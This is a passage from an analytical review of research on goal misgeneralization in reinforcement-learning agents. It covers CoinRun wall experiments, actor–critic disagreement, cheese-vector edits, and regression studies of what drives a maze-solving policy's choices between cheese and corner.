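Langosco and colleagues let agents walk through the end wall to distinguish an agent that moves right from one that heads for the wall.

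| Goal | Expected behavior at a permeable wall |
|---|---|
| Move right | Passes through and keeps going |
| Go to the wall | Stops there, or returns after passing through |

In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. If the runs are treated as independent, the true rate of exceptions is probably below 2.6% (a one-sided 95% bound). This bound applies only to the agent or agents tested, and the researchers do not report whether the runs came from more than one training seed.

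The researchers also recorded the critic's estimate during these runs. In a typical run, the estimate was highest around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin usually was in training. The agent then continued through the wall. If it had been acting to keep the estimate high, it would have stayed or come back.

The player in CoinRun has momentum, so an agent heading for the wall might overshoot, but it would have no reason to keep moving right afterwards. A habit from training is harder to rule out. Training episodes ended at the coin, so the agent never had to stop at the wall or return to it. An agent that had learned to run right whenever it saw a tall wall ahead might keep pressing right as it passed through. On the other side, it would see the wall from a position it never reached in training.

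The test is therefore strong evidence against the idea that the agent tries to be at the wall and can approach it from either side. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the agent uses the wall as a cue to run right. An experimenter could test for such a cue by placing a tall wall to the left of the starting point, with open ground on both sides. An agent drawn to walls should sometimes go left, while an agent that moves right should ignore the wall.

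### Why the actor and critic can disagree

The actor and the critic share the convolutional part of the network, but each has its own layers on top. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the two have different inductive biases, meaning they tend to learn different things from the same training.

This could happen in CoinRun because the actor and critic have different tasks. To predict reward, the critic has to estimate how close the agent is to finishing, and a tall wall coming into view is an excellent sign that the end is near. The actor only has to choose good actions, and moving right is usually a good choice whether or not the wall is in view, so the actor can do well without detecting the wall. In the original game, moving right also leads to the places the critic values most, so the difference doesn't reduce reward and training doesn't correct it.

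Langosco and colleagues describe the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They add that an agent could misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation. Testing the critic therefore can't replace testing where the agent goes.

### Attribution maps and Hilton's objections

To investigate which part of the picture produces the critic's high estimates at the end of the level, Langosco and colleagues made attribution maps, which show how strongly a tiny change in each pixel would affect the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The researchers considered only the strength of the effect because its direction was hard to interpret: saws sometimes appeared to raise the estimate. They caution that the coin may still have mattered somewhat.

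The maps have other limits. The researchers divided each map by its own largest value, so a reader can't compare the strength of an effect between two images. They also blurred the maps, which can make a small coin fade more than a tall wall. The effect of a tiny change to a pixel may also be a poor guide to the effect of removing the whole coin. Comparing images with and without a coin tests that more directly.

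The 2021 analysis by jbkjr and Langosco used the published network and tools from *Understanding RL Vision*. The tools showed the coin raising the critic's value estimate in ordinary levels, but generally not in levels with relocated coins. Jbkjr and Langosco confirmed that this network's agent also ran past relocated coins, which was the failure they wanted to study.

Jacob Hilton objected that the network came from the original CoinRun while the test levels came from the Procgen version. The original game draws two small gray squares in the top left of the image, and their shades show how fast the player is moving horizontally and vertically. According to *Understanding RL Vision*, the squares let a network without memory infer the player's motion from a single image. The Procgen levels had no such squares, so the altered levels removed the information about speed as well as moving the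 coin. Hilton noted that the article's supplementary material included networks for both versions, so others could check how much the difference mattered.

Hilton's other main objection was that jbkjr and Langosco had used the altered levels both to select features and to measure how those features affected the critic's estimate. The selection could have missed a coin feature whose effect had only weakened, making it seem to have disappeared. Hilton suggested selecting the features on ordinary levels and measuring their effects on the altered ones. If the coin feature's effect was weaker there, earlier layers might be responding less to the coin, or later layers might be giving that response less weight. He thought it was probably a mixture of both.

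Hilton also warned against reading too much into the images that activate a feature most strongly, because most of them may contain coins even if the feature depends only slightly on coins.

An experiment in *Understanding RL Vision* shows that an analysis of features can miss much of how a network detects an object. The researchers edited the network to suppress the feature that seemed to detect saws, then tested it on 10,000 levels. The share of levels that the agent failed because of a saw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. When they instead left the network unedited and made the saws invisible, the share was 32.20%. The edit produced only about 39% of the increase that invisible saws did, so the network must have had other ways of detecting saws. A network could likewise have ways of detecting a relocated coin that the 2021 analysis did not find.

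### Lengthening the walk to the cheese

Maze is better suited to such edits because only the mouse moves and the whole maze is in view. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the mouse that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in the top right 5 × 5 squares. In random mazes, the straight-line distance to the cheese tends to increase with the walking distance, so it is hard to tell which one affects whether this mouse goes to the cheese or toward the corner.

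The analysts separated walking distance from straight-line distance by editing the walls by hand. Suppose the cheese is six squares to the right of the decision square, along a straight corridor. An editor blocks the third square and opens a bypass that leaves the corridor just before the block, goes two squares down, two across and two up, and rejoins the corridor. The walk is now ten steps instead of six, but the cheese, the decision square and the corner haven't moved, so the straight-line distances between them are the same. The first step toward the cheese is also still to the right, which matters because the mouse may have a general tendency to move right or up.

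Mini and colleagues show a pair of mazes that differ in this way, and the mouse was far less likely to pursue the cheese in the maze with the longer walk. They present the pair under the heading "Speculation on Causality". One pair isn't enough to establish how large the effect usually is.

For these edits, the analysts measured the probability that the mouse's first move from the decision square was toward the cheese, rather than how often the mouse reached the cheese. The program samples each move from the actor's probabilities, so a longer walk gives the mouse more chances to make a wrong move. If each move has a 98% chance of being correct, the mouse completes a 5-step walk without an error 90% of the time and a 20-step walk only 67% of the time. It would therefore reach distant cheese less often even if it were equally likely to set out toward near and distant cheese.

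This result doesn't show why the mouse turned away. Discounting can hardly be the reason, since 20 extra steps reduce the value of the cheese by only 2%. The network may respond less strongly to cheese when the walk is long, or the mouse may lack the skill to trace a long, winding route and so fail to detect which branch leads to the cheese. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could put the corner at the end of an equally winding route and check whether the mouse still finds the correct branch.

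In an earlier post, also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) compare the mouse's behavior in two mazes. The mouse went four squares out of its way to get the cheese in one maze but would not go two squares out of its way in the other, even though the cheese there was closer both in a straight line and along the maze's paths. The cheese it ignored was farther from the top right corner. Distance to the cheese alone therefore cannot explain the mouse's choices.

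### The same maze with and without cheese

The simplest edit removes the cheese and leaves the walls unchanged. The analysts mapped its effect across the whole maze without running any episodes. They placed the mouse on each open square in turn, recorded the actor's probabilities and drew an arrow. The arrow's horizontal part is the probability of moving right minus that of moving left, and its vertical part is the probability of moving up minus that of moving down. If the arrows point toward the cheese when it is present and toward the corner when it is absent, the cheese is influencing the mouse. A very short arrow is ambiguous, because the mouse may be likely to stay where it is or equally likely to move in opposite directions.

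Mini and colleagues used pairs of images with and without cheese mainly to study the network's internals. With the mouse on its starting square, they recorded 32,768 activations from a layer about halfway through the network, once with the cheese and once without it. They called the difference between the two sets the "cheese vector". They then left the cheese in the maze and subtracted the vector from the activations wherever the mouse went.

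In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector substantially reduced the probability of moving toward the cheese at the decision square. In two of the mazes shown, the modified mouse behaved as the ordinary mouse did when the cheese was absent. In a third, it behaved differently, so subtracting the vector only approximates hiding the cheese.

Adding the cheese vector had no noticeable effect on the mouse's choices. Turner and colleagues suggest that the network already detects the cheese, so a stronger signal for it changes little. They also checked whether any disturbance of similar size would stop the mouse from seeking cheese. Random numbers made its behavior somewhat incoherent, while subtracting the cheese vector mostly redirected it toward the top right.

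These results show that this mouse responds to the cheese. They are consistent with the finding that the coin made no difference to CoinRun's critic, because this mouse trained with the cheese in many positions and the comparison tests the actor rather than the critic.

Mini and colleagues also removed the cheese from 100 mazes and put it back on one square at a time, to see how much its presence attracted the mouse to each square. They measured this with the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct route to a square:

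*P*<sub>path</sub> = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>t</sub>)<sup>1/*t*</sup>

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>t</sub> are the probabilities of the *t* correct moves. If every move has a 98% chance of being correct, the score is 0.98 for a route of any length, so long routes don't score lower for their length. Placing cheese on a square attracted the mouse there more effectively than any direct change to activations that the researchers tried. They infer that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they had not identified.

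However, the score can be high even when the mouse usually takes a wrong turn. Suppose a 20-step route has one fork where the mouse takes the correct branch only 5% of the time, and it makes each of the other 19 moves correctly 99% of the time. The score is about 0.85, but the mouse follows the whole route without an error only about 4% of the time. The score is useful for comparing squares at different distances, but the first move at the fork shows more clearly which goal the mouse pursues.

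The University of Cape Town study of a Heist agent used a similar edit. At each step of a recorded run through a T-shaped maze, the researchers made four versions of the image, each with a different object in the same place: a blue key, a green key, a red key or the gem. The agent's position and route were the same in all four. The same parts of the network responded to every object, but with different strengths. Because the route was fixed, the comparison shows how the network distinguishes the objects but not which one the agent would choose.

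### Edits that change more than one thing

An edit can still change more than the experimenter intended. Mini and colleagues also edited mazes so that the mouse could reach a square farther up in the top right, and found that this strengthened its attraction to the corner. They calculated a "top-right vector" from the edited and original mazes. According to the appendix, only the walls differed between the two mazes. But the formula in the main text includes cheese in the original maze and none in the edited one, and subtracts the activations in the opposite order. If the formula describes what they did, the vector combines the effects of adding the new route and removing the cheese.

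Changing only one thing may still produce a scene that never occurred in training. Every training maze had cheese, and no CoinRun agent had been beyond the end wall. The network's response to such a scene may come from the unfamiliarity rather than the agent's goal. A test on the ordinary Maze game has less of this problem because the game's own generator makes every level, although the cheese may still be where the agent has never seen it.

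An experimenter can check for this with a control edit, such as adding a wall in a dead end far from both the cheese and the corner. This edit changes the picture about as much as blocking a corridor does, but leaves the two routes as they were. If it changes the mouse's choice at the decision square by a similar amount, the effect of lengthening the walk is weak evidence of the mouse's attraction to the cheese.

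## Predicting the mouse's choice across random mazes

To find out how much the distance to the cheese matters in ordinary mazes, later analysts ran a trained mouse through thousands of random mazes and looked for measurements that predict whether it gets the cheese. A hand-edited pair of mazes can show only that a longer walk to the cheese changes the mouse's first move in that pair. Random placement helps because it puts the cheese at many different distances from the mouse and the corner.

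Mini and colleagues again used the mouse trained with the cheese in the top right 5 × 5 squares, not the one from the original Maze experiment. They report that the 5 × 5 mouse often pursued cheese outside that region, while agents trained with the cheese in the corner or within the top right 2 × 2 squares did not.

### Where the two routes part

In a 13 × 13 maze, the mouse might start in the bottom-left corner, with a corridor running up the left side and then along the top to the top-right corner. If the cheese is halfway along the top, the mouse will reach it on the way to the corner, so the run is consistent with either goal, the cheese or the corner.

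Now suppose a side passage leaves the corridor halfway up the left side and runs straight across to a dead end at the right-hand edge, where the cheese is. The entrance to the passage is the decision square, where the mouse has to choose. From there, the cheese is 12 steps away and the corner is 18. The cheese is 6 squares directly below the corner, but the walk between them is 30 steps.

In *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, Grietzer and Turner (2023) ran the mouse once in each of 10,000 random mazes and kept 5,239 that had a decision square. Mazes without one could not be used to tell which of the two destinations the mouse was choosing. According to Mini and colleagues, the 5,239 also exclude mazes with the cheese in the training region, so more than 5,239 of the original mazes may have had a decision square.

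The mouse got the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes that were kept. If it also got the cheese in all the excluded mazes, its success rate over the full 10,000 would be about 85%, which would make it look more attracted to cheese than it was.

In the 5,239 mazes, the mouse had to leave the route to the corner to reach the cheese, so it can rarely have got there by accident. The misses are harder to interpret because the analysts tried to predict only whether the mouse reached the cheese, and a mouse that missed it did not always go to the corner. Mini and colleagues show one maze in which the mouse settled toward the bottom right.

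### Predictions from a single distance

The analysts used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of measurements:

*P*(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), where *z* = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …

Here each *x* is a distance and each *b* is a coefficient fitted to the data. If a coefficient is negative, the mouse is less likely to get the cheese as that distance increases. Grietzer and Turner fitted each regression to 80% of the mazes, tested it on the rest and averaged the results over many random splits. Always guessing that the mouse gets the cheese would be right 71.4% of the time, so a useful regression has to be right more often.

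They tried 11 measurements one at a time, and six beat the guess.

| Distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cheese to the top right 5 × 5 region, straight line | 77.5% |
| Cheese to the corner, straight line | 77.3% |
| Decision square to the cheese, straight line | 76.1% |
| Decision square to the cheese, steps | 75.4% |
| Cheese to the 5 × 5 region, steps | 73.5% |
| Cheese to the corner, steps | 73.2% |

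All six coefficients were negative. The mouse was more likely to get the cheese when it was close to the decision square or to where cheese had been in training. The distance from the decision square to the corner, whether in steps or in a straight line, did not by itself help predict the mouse's choice.

Turner and colleagues also plotted how often the mouse found the cheese at each position relative to the corner. The mouse always found cheese in the training region, and found it less often the farther away it was. But large distances occur only in large mazes, so these plots combine the effects of distance and maze size.

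An experiment on the network's activations gives more direct evidence that the cheese's position matters. Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids called channels, and Mini and colleagues found 11 that track where the cheese is. They replaced the activations in those channels with ones from another maze, without changing the image the network received. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. In their examples, the mouse went toward the cheese's location from the other maze when that location was near the training region and ignored it when it was far away.

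### Distances that go together

The single-distance results cannot show which distances matter, because many of the distances are correlated with each other. For example, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese has a correlation of 0.886 with the straight-line distance between them. A regression that includes both can separate their effects only through mazes where the two differ, such as those where a winding path leads to nearby cheese.

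The variance inflation factor measures how much this overlap increases the uncertainty of a coefficient:

VIF = 1 / (1 − *R*²)

*R*² is the share of the variation in one distance that the other distances in the regression account for. When the regression contains these two distances and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the first two have variance inflation factors of about 4.65, so their standard errors are about 2.2 times as large as they would be if the three distances were uncorrelated. With all six distances in the regression, the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and to the 5 × 5 region have factors of about 108, because they measure almost the same thing.

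When predictors are this strongly correlated, a coefficient can change sign. Grietzer and Turner therefore looked for distances whose coefficients stayed negative when other distances were added to the regression.

| Distance | Coefficient with six distances | Coefficient with three |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to the corner, straight line | −2.522 | −1.405 |
| Decision square to the cheese, steps | −1.200 | −0.577 |
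| Decision square to the cheese, straight line | −0.523 | −0.516 |
| Cheese to the corner, steps | 1.142 | – |
| Cheese to the 5 × 5 region, straight line | 0.282 | – |
| Cheese to the 5 × 5 region, steps | −0.003 | – |
| **Accuracy** | **84.1%** | **82.4%** |

The coefficients on the first three distances stayed negative across 2,000 random splits. (The 2023 paper by Mini and colleagues gives the third as +0.523, but this must be a misprint, since according to the accompanying text its sign never changed.) With those three distances alone, the regression was wrong in 17.6% of mazes, compared with 28.6% for the simple guess.

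The 2,000 splits all came from the same mazes, so their agreement shows only that the result does not depend on how the analysts divided the data. The analysts also chose the three distances after seeing the results of many regressions. Grietzer and Turner themselves call the procedure "non-rigorous" and warn against relying on the size of the coefficients.

A reader also cannot use the coefficients to calculate the mouse's chances in a particular maze, because the analysts do not state how they scaled the distances. If the units were squares and steps, the three-distance regression would give the mouse at most a 0.1% chance of reaching cheese outside the training region, since that cheese is at least 5 squares from the corner and at least one step from the decision square. The mouse actually got the cheese in most mazes, so the units cannot be squares and steps.

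### A longer walk to the corner

Grietzer and Turner chose not to interpret the distances whose signs changed, but one of those changes has a simple explanation. Because the maze has no loops, the only path from the cheese to the corner passes through the decision square:

steps from cheese to corner = steps from decision square to cheese + steps from decision square to corner

In the 13 × 13 example, the total is 12 + 18 = 30. If a regression controls for the steps from the decision square to the cheese, any increase in the total must come from a longer walk to the corner. The positive coefficient of 1.142 therefore suggests that the mouse is more likely to get the cheese when the corner is a longer walk away.

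An earlier regression gave a similar result. Turner and colleagues used four distances to predict the outcome with 83.3% accuracy, in a set of mazes where the simple guess was right 69.1% of the time. Three coefficients were negative, but the coefficient for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the 5 × 5 region was positive (1.326). They had expected it to be negative, since a decision square far from the region is less like the ones in training. They later concluded that the positive coefficient was probably a statistical artifact.

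One commenter thought the positive sign made sense if the mouse tends to choose the destination that takes less effort to reach. When the corner is far from the decision square, reaching it takes more effort, so the cheese should be relatively attractive. The distance could still be useless as a single predictor, because when the decision square is far from the corner, the cheese often is too, and the mouse is less likely to pursue cheese that is far from the corner. The two effects could roughly cancel out.

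Adding the steps from the cheese to the corner raised the accuracy of the three-distance regression from 82.4% to 84.1%, or about 89 more correct predictions across 5,239 mazes. Either distance from the decision square to the cheese added less accuracy when the other was already included. The gain doesn't prove that the mouse compares the two walks, because a mouse that sets out for a distant corner also has more chances to take a wrong turn, come back and find the cheese, and the analysts would count that run as a success.

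### The straight-line distance to the cheese

Turner and colleagues were particularly interested in whether the mouse's choice depends on the straight-line distance to the cheese as well as the length of the path. If an agent simply discounts future reward, only path length should affect its choice. They had predicted an effect of straight-line distance before the project, and they seemed to find one in the first batch of mazes.

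| Distances in the regression | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without cheese to corner, straight line | 75.9% |
| Without decision square to cheese, steps | 81.9% |
| Without decision square to cheese, straight line | 81.7% |

Leaving out either of the two distances from the decision square to the cheese has little effect on accuracy, because the other supplies most of the same information. Leaving out both reduces accuracy to 77.3%, the same as using the corner distance alone. The mazes therefore provide good evidence that distance from the decision square to the cheese matters, but not good evidence about which of the two distances matters.

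Adding the straight-line distance improved the predictions by 0.7 points, or about 37 mazes. If the regressions with and without it disagreed on about 5% of the mazes (about 262), and each was equally likely to be right on those, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 16 mazes. A difference of 37 would then be suggestive, but too small to rely on after a search through many regressions.

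In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out the straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy. Grietzer and Turner describe this as their biggest source of doubt about the effect, and claim only weak evidence for it. Mini and colleagues are less cautious in the later paper. They write that visual proximity activates the pursuit of cheese and that their conclusions held in another set of 10,000 mazes, but they don't mention this exception.

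They also fitted the three-distance regression to 13 agents trained with cheese regions from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15, using about 550 mazes for each. The coefficients for steps to the cheese and for the cheese's straight-line distance to the corner were negative for every agent. The coefficient for straight-line distance to the cheese was negative for nine agents, zero for three and positive for one. Their fitting method shrinks weak coefficients to exactly zero, so the zeros mean this distance added little for those three agents.

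*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) also tests the 5 × 5 mouse in mazes without walls. Cheese strongly affected the mouse's moves when it was close but hardly at all when far away. The post presents this as support for the straight-line effect, but without walls, cheese that is close in a straight line is also a short walk away, so the test cannot separate the effect of straight-line distance from that of walking distance.

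The same post also shows that the mouse's network holds information about distant cheese even when the cheese has little effect on the mouse's moves. From the activations in most layers, simple classifiers could detect with perfect accuracy whether cheese was present, wherever the mouse and the cheese were.

### What kind of goal would produce these choices

The simplest explanation is that the mouse wants both the cheese and the corner, each by a fixed amount, and discounts them according to the walk. If they are worth *V*<sub>cheese</sub> and *V*<sub>corner</sub>, and are *a* and *b* steps from the decision square, the mouse should choose the cheese when

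*V*<sub>cheese</sub> × γ<sup>*a*</sup> > *V*<sub>corner</sub> × γ<sup>*b*</sup>

With the training discount factor, γ = 0.999, a mouse that valued the cheese 5% more than the corner would choose the cheese unless the walk to it was at least 49 steps longer than the walk to the corner. This explanation correctly predicts the signs of the coefficients for the two walks. It doesn't explain why the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner still has a strongly negative coefficient (−2.181) when the regression includes both walks.

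Grietzer and Turner suggest a single, more complicated goal that might account for this. The mouse would receive some value on every step for being close to the top right and a fixed amount for reaching the cheese. It would discount both, and it would not know that taking the cheese ends the episode. Cheese near the corner would be attractive because the mouse could collect it without spending long away from the top right. They doubt this model would predict the mouse's choices well, but say it deserves a fair test.

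They prefer an explanation based on shard theory, the idea that training produces several "shards", each of which influences decisions more strongly in some situations than in others. In training, the mouse earned reward for approaching cheese that was close to it and close to the top right, so the part of the network that pursues cheese might have more influence in similar situations. Mini and colleagues take the same view, describing the mouse as having "multiple, context-dependent goals".

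They argue that if maze features predict which way the mouse goes, it must choose its goal by context and not at random. Predictability does rule out a random choice, but a mouse with two fixed goals would also be predictable, because it would go to the cheese when the cheese was a short walk away. The effect of the cheese's distance from the corner is much better evidence for context-dependent goals, although a more complicated single goal could also explain it.

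Data from the decision square alone cannot settle this, as Grietzer and Turner acknowledge, because those data do not show whether the mouse's priorities change as it moves. Maps of its likely moves from every square could settle it. Turner and colleagues show a maze in which the mouse heads for the top right corner from a point just three squares above the cheese. If the mouse would have gone to the cheese from one square closer, a model with fixed values could explain the switch only if the two options were almost equally attractive.

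The mouse may tend toward the top right because it has a habit of following certain kinds of corridor up and to the right, rather than a goal of reaching a particular place. In mazes without walls or cheese, it favored the upper right corner only when it was near an edge or another corner. In the middle, it had no clear preferred direction. However, these mazes are so unlike the training mazes that the mouse's behavior in them may be a poor guide to its usual habits.

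A commenter on Grietzer and Turner's post suspected that the network was too weak, and predicted that better training would produce a mouse that nearly always found the cheese. Turner replied that a network with a quarter as many channels per layer had also learned to get the cheese every time in training. That shows the network is large enough for the training task, but not that this mouse can find its way to cheese in the bottom right.

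### A direction signal inside and outside the training region

Another analyst of the same network looked for the point where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner become confused. Some channels in the last convolutional layer seemed to indicate which way to go. For example, a high total in channel 73 usually meant the mouse should go right to get the cheese.

The analyst tested this in 25 × 25 mazes with the mouse on the decision square, and selected cases where the channel's total was above 30.

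| When channel 73 was high | Cheese in the training region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The route to the cheese led right | 98% | 33% |
| The route to the corner led right | 2% | 67% |
| The mouse went right | 98% | 98% |

The mouse followed the signal equally reliably in both settings, but outside the training region the signal usually pointed toward the corner. Channel 121, which indicated "up", behaved similarly.

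This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving the training region, because the decision square also tends to be closer to the cheese when the cheese is in the region, and the analyst did not control for that distance. The corner is also always up and to the right of the mouse, so a channel that responded to any open path on the right would point toward the corner more often than toward cheese in a random place.

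The analyst then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15 × 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%, so the channel must affect where the mouse goes. But the improvement doesn't show that the change made the mouse seek cheese, because a mouse that is less inclined to go up will reach the bottom right more often even if it ignores the cheese. Repeating the test with the cheese invisible would show how much of the improvement came from the mouse being less inclined to go up.

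### What random mazes leave uncontrolled

Two random mazes that differ in one distance usually differ in many other ways. Cheese that is far from the corner requires a large maze, which also has longer routes and more junctions where the mouse can go wrong. The regressions adjust only for the distances the analysts included, and only approximately, because they assume that each extra unit of distance changes *z* by a fixed amount. In reality, an extra 10 steps might matter a great deal when the cheese is close and very little when it is far away.

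Running the mouse only once in each maze also limits how accurate the predictions can be. If the mouse has a 70% chance of getting the cheese in a maze, even an analyst who knows that probability will be wrong 30% of the time. The remaining errors therefore do not measure how much of the mouse's behavior the three distances fail to explain. Grietzer and Turner suspect that the effect of straight-line distance would be clearer if they predicted the actor's probabilities near the decision square instead of the outcome of a run.

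Hand-edited mazes avoid most of these problems. Grietzer and Turner report that lengthening only the walk to the cheese reliably made the mouse less likely to set out toward it, which supports the regression result for steps. Changing the straight-line distance without changing the walk was harder, and their few attempts gave mixed results. More edits of this kind would test the effect of straight-line distance better than another 10,000 random mazes.
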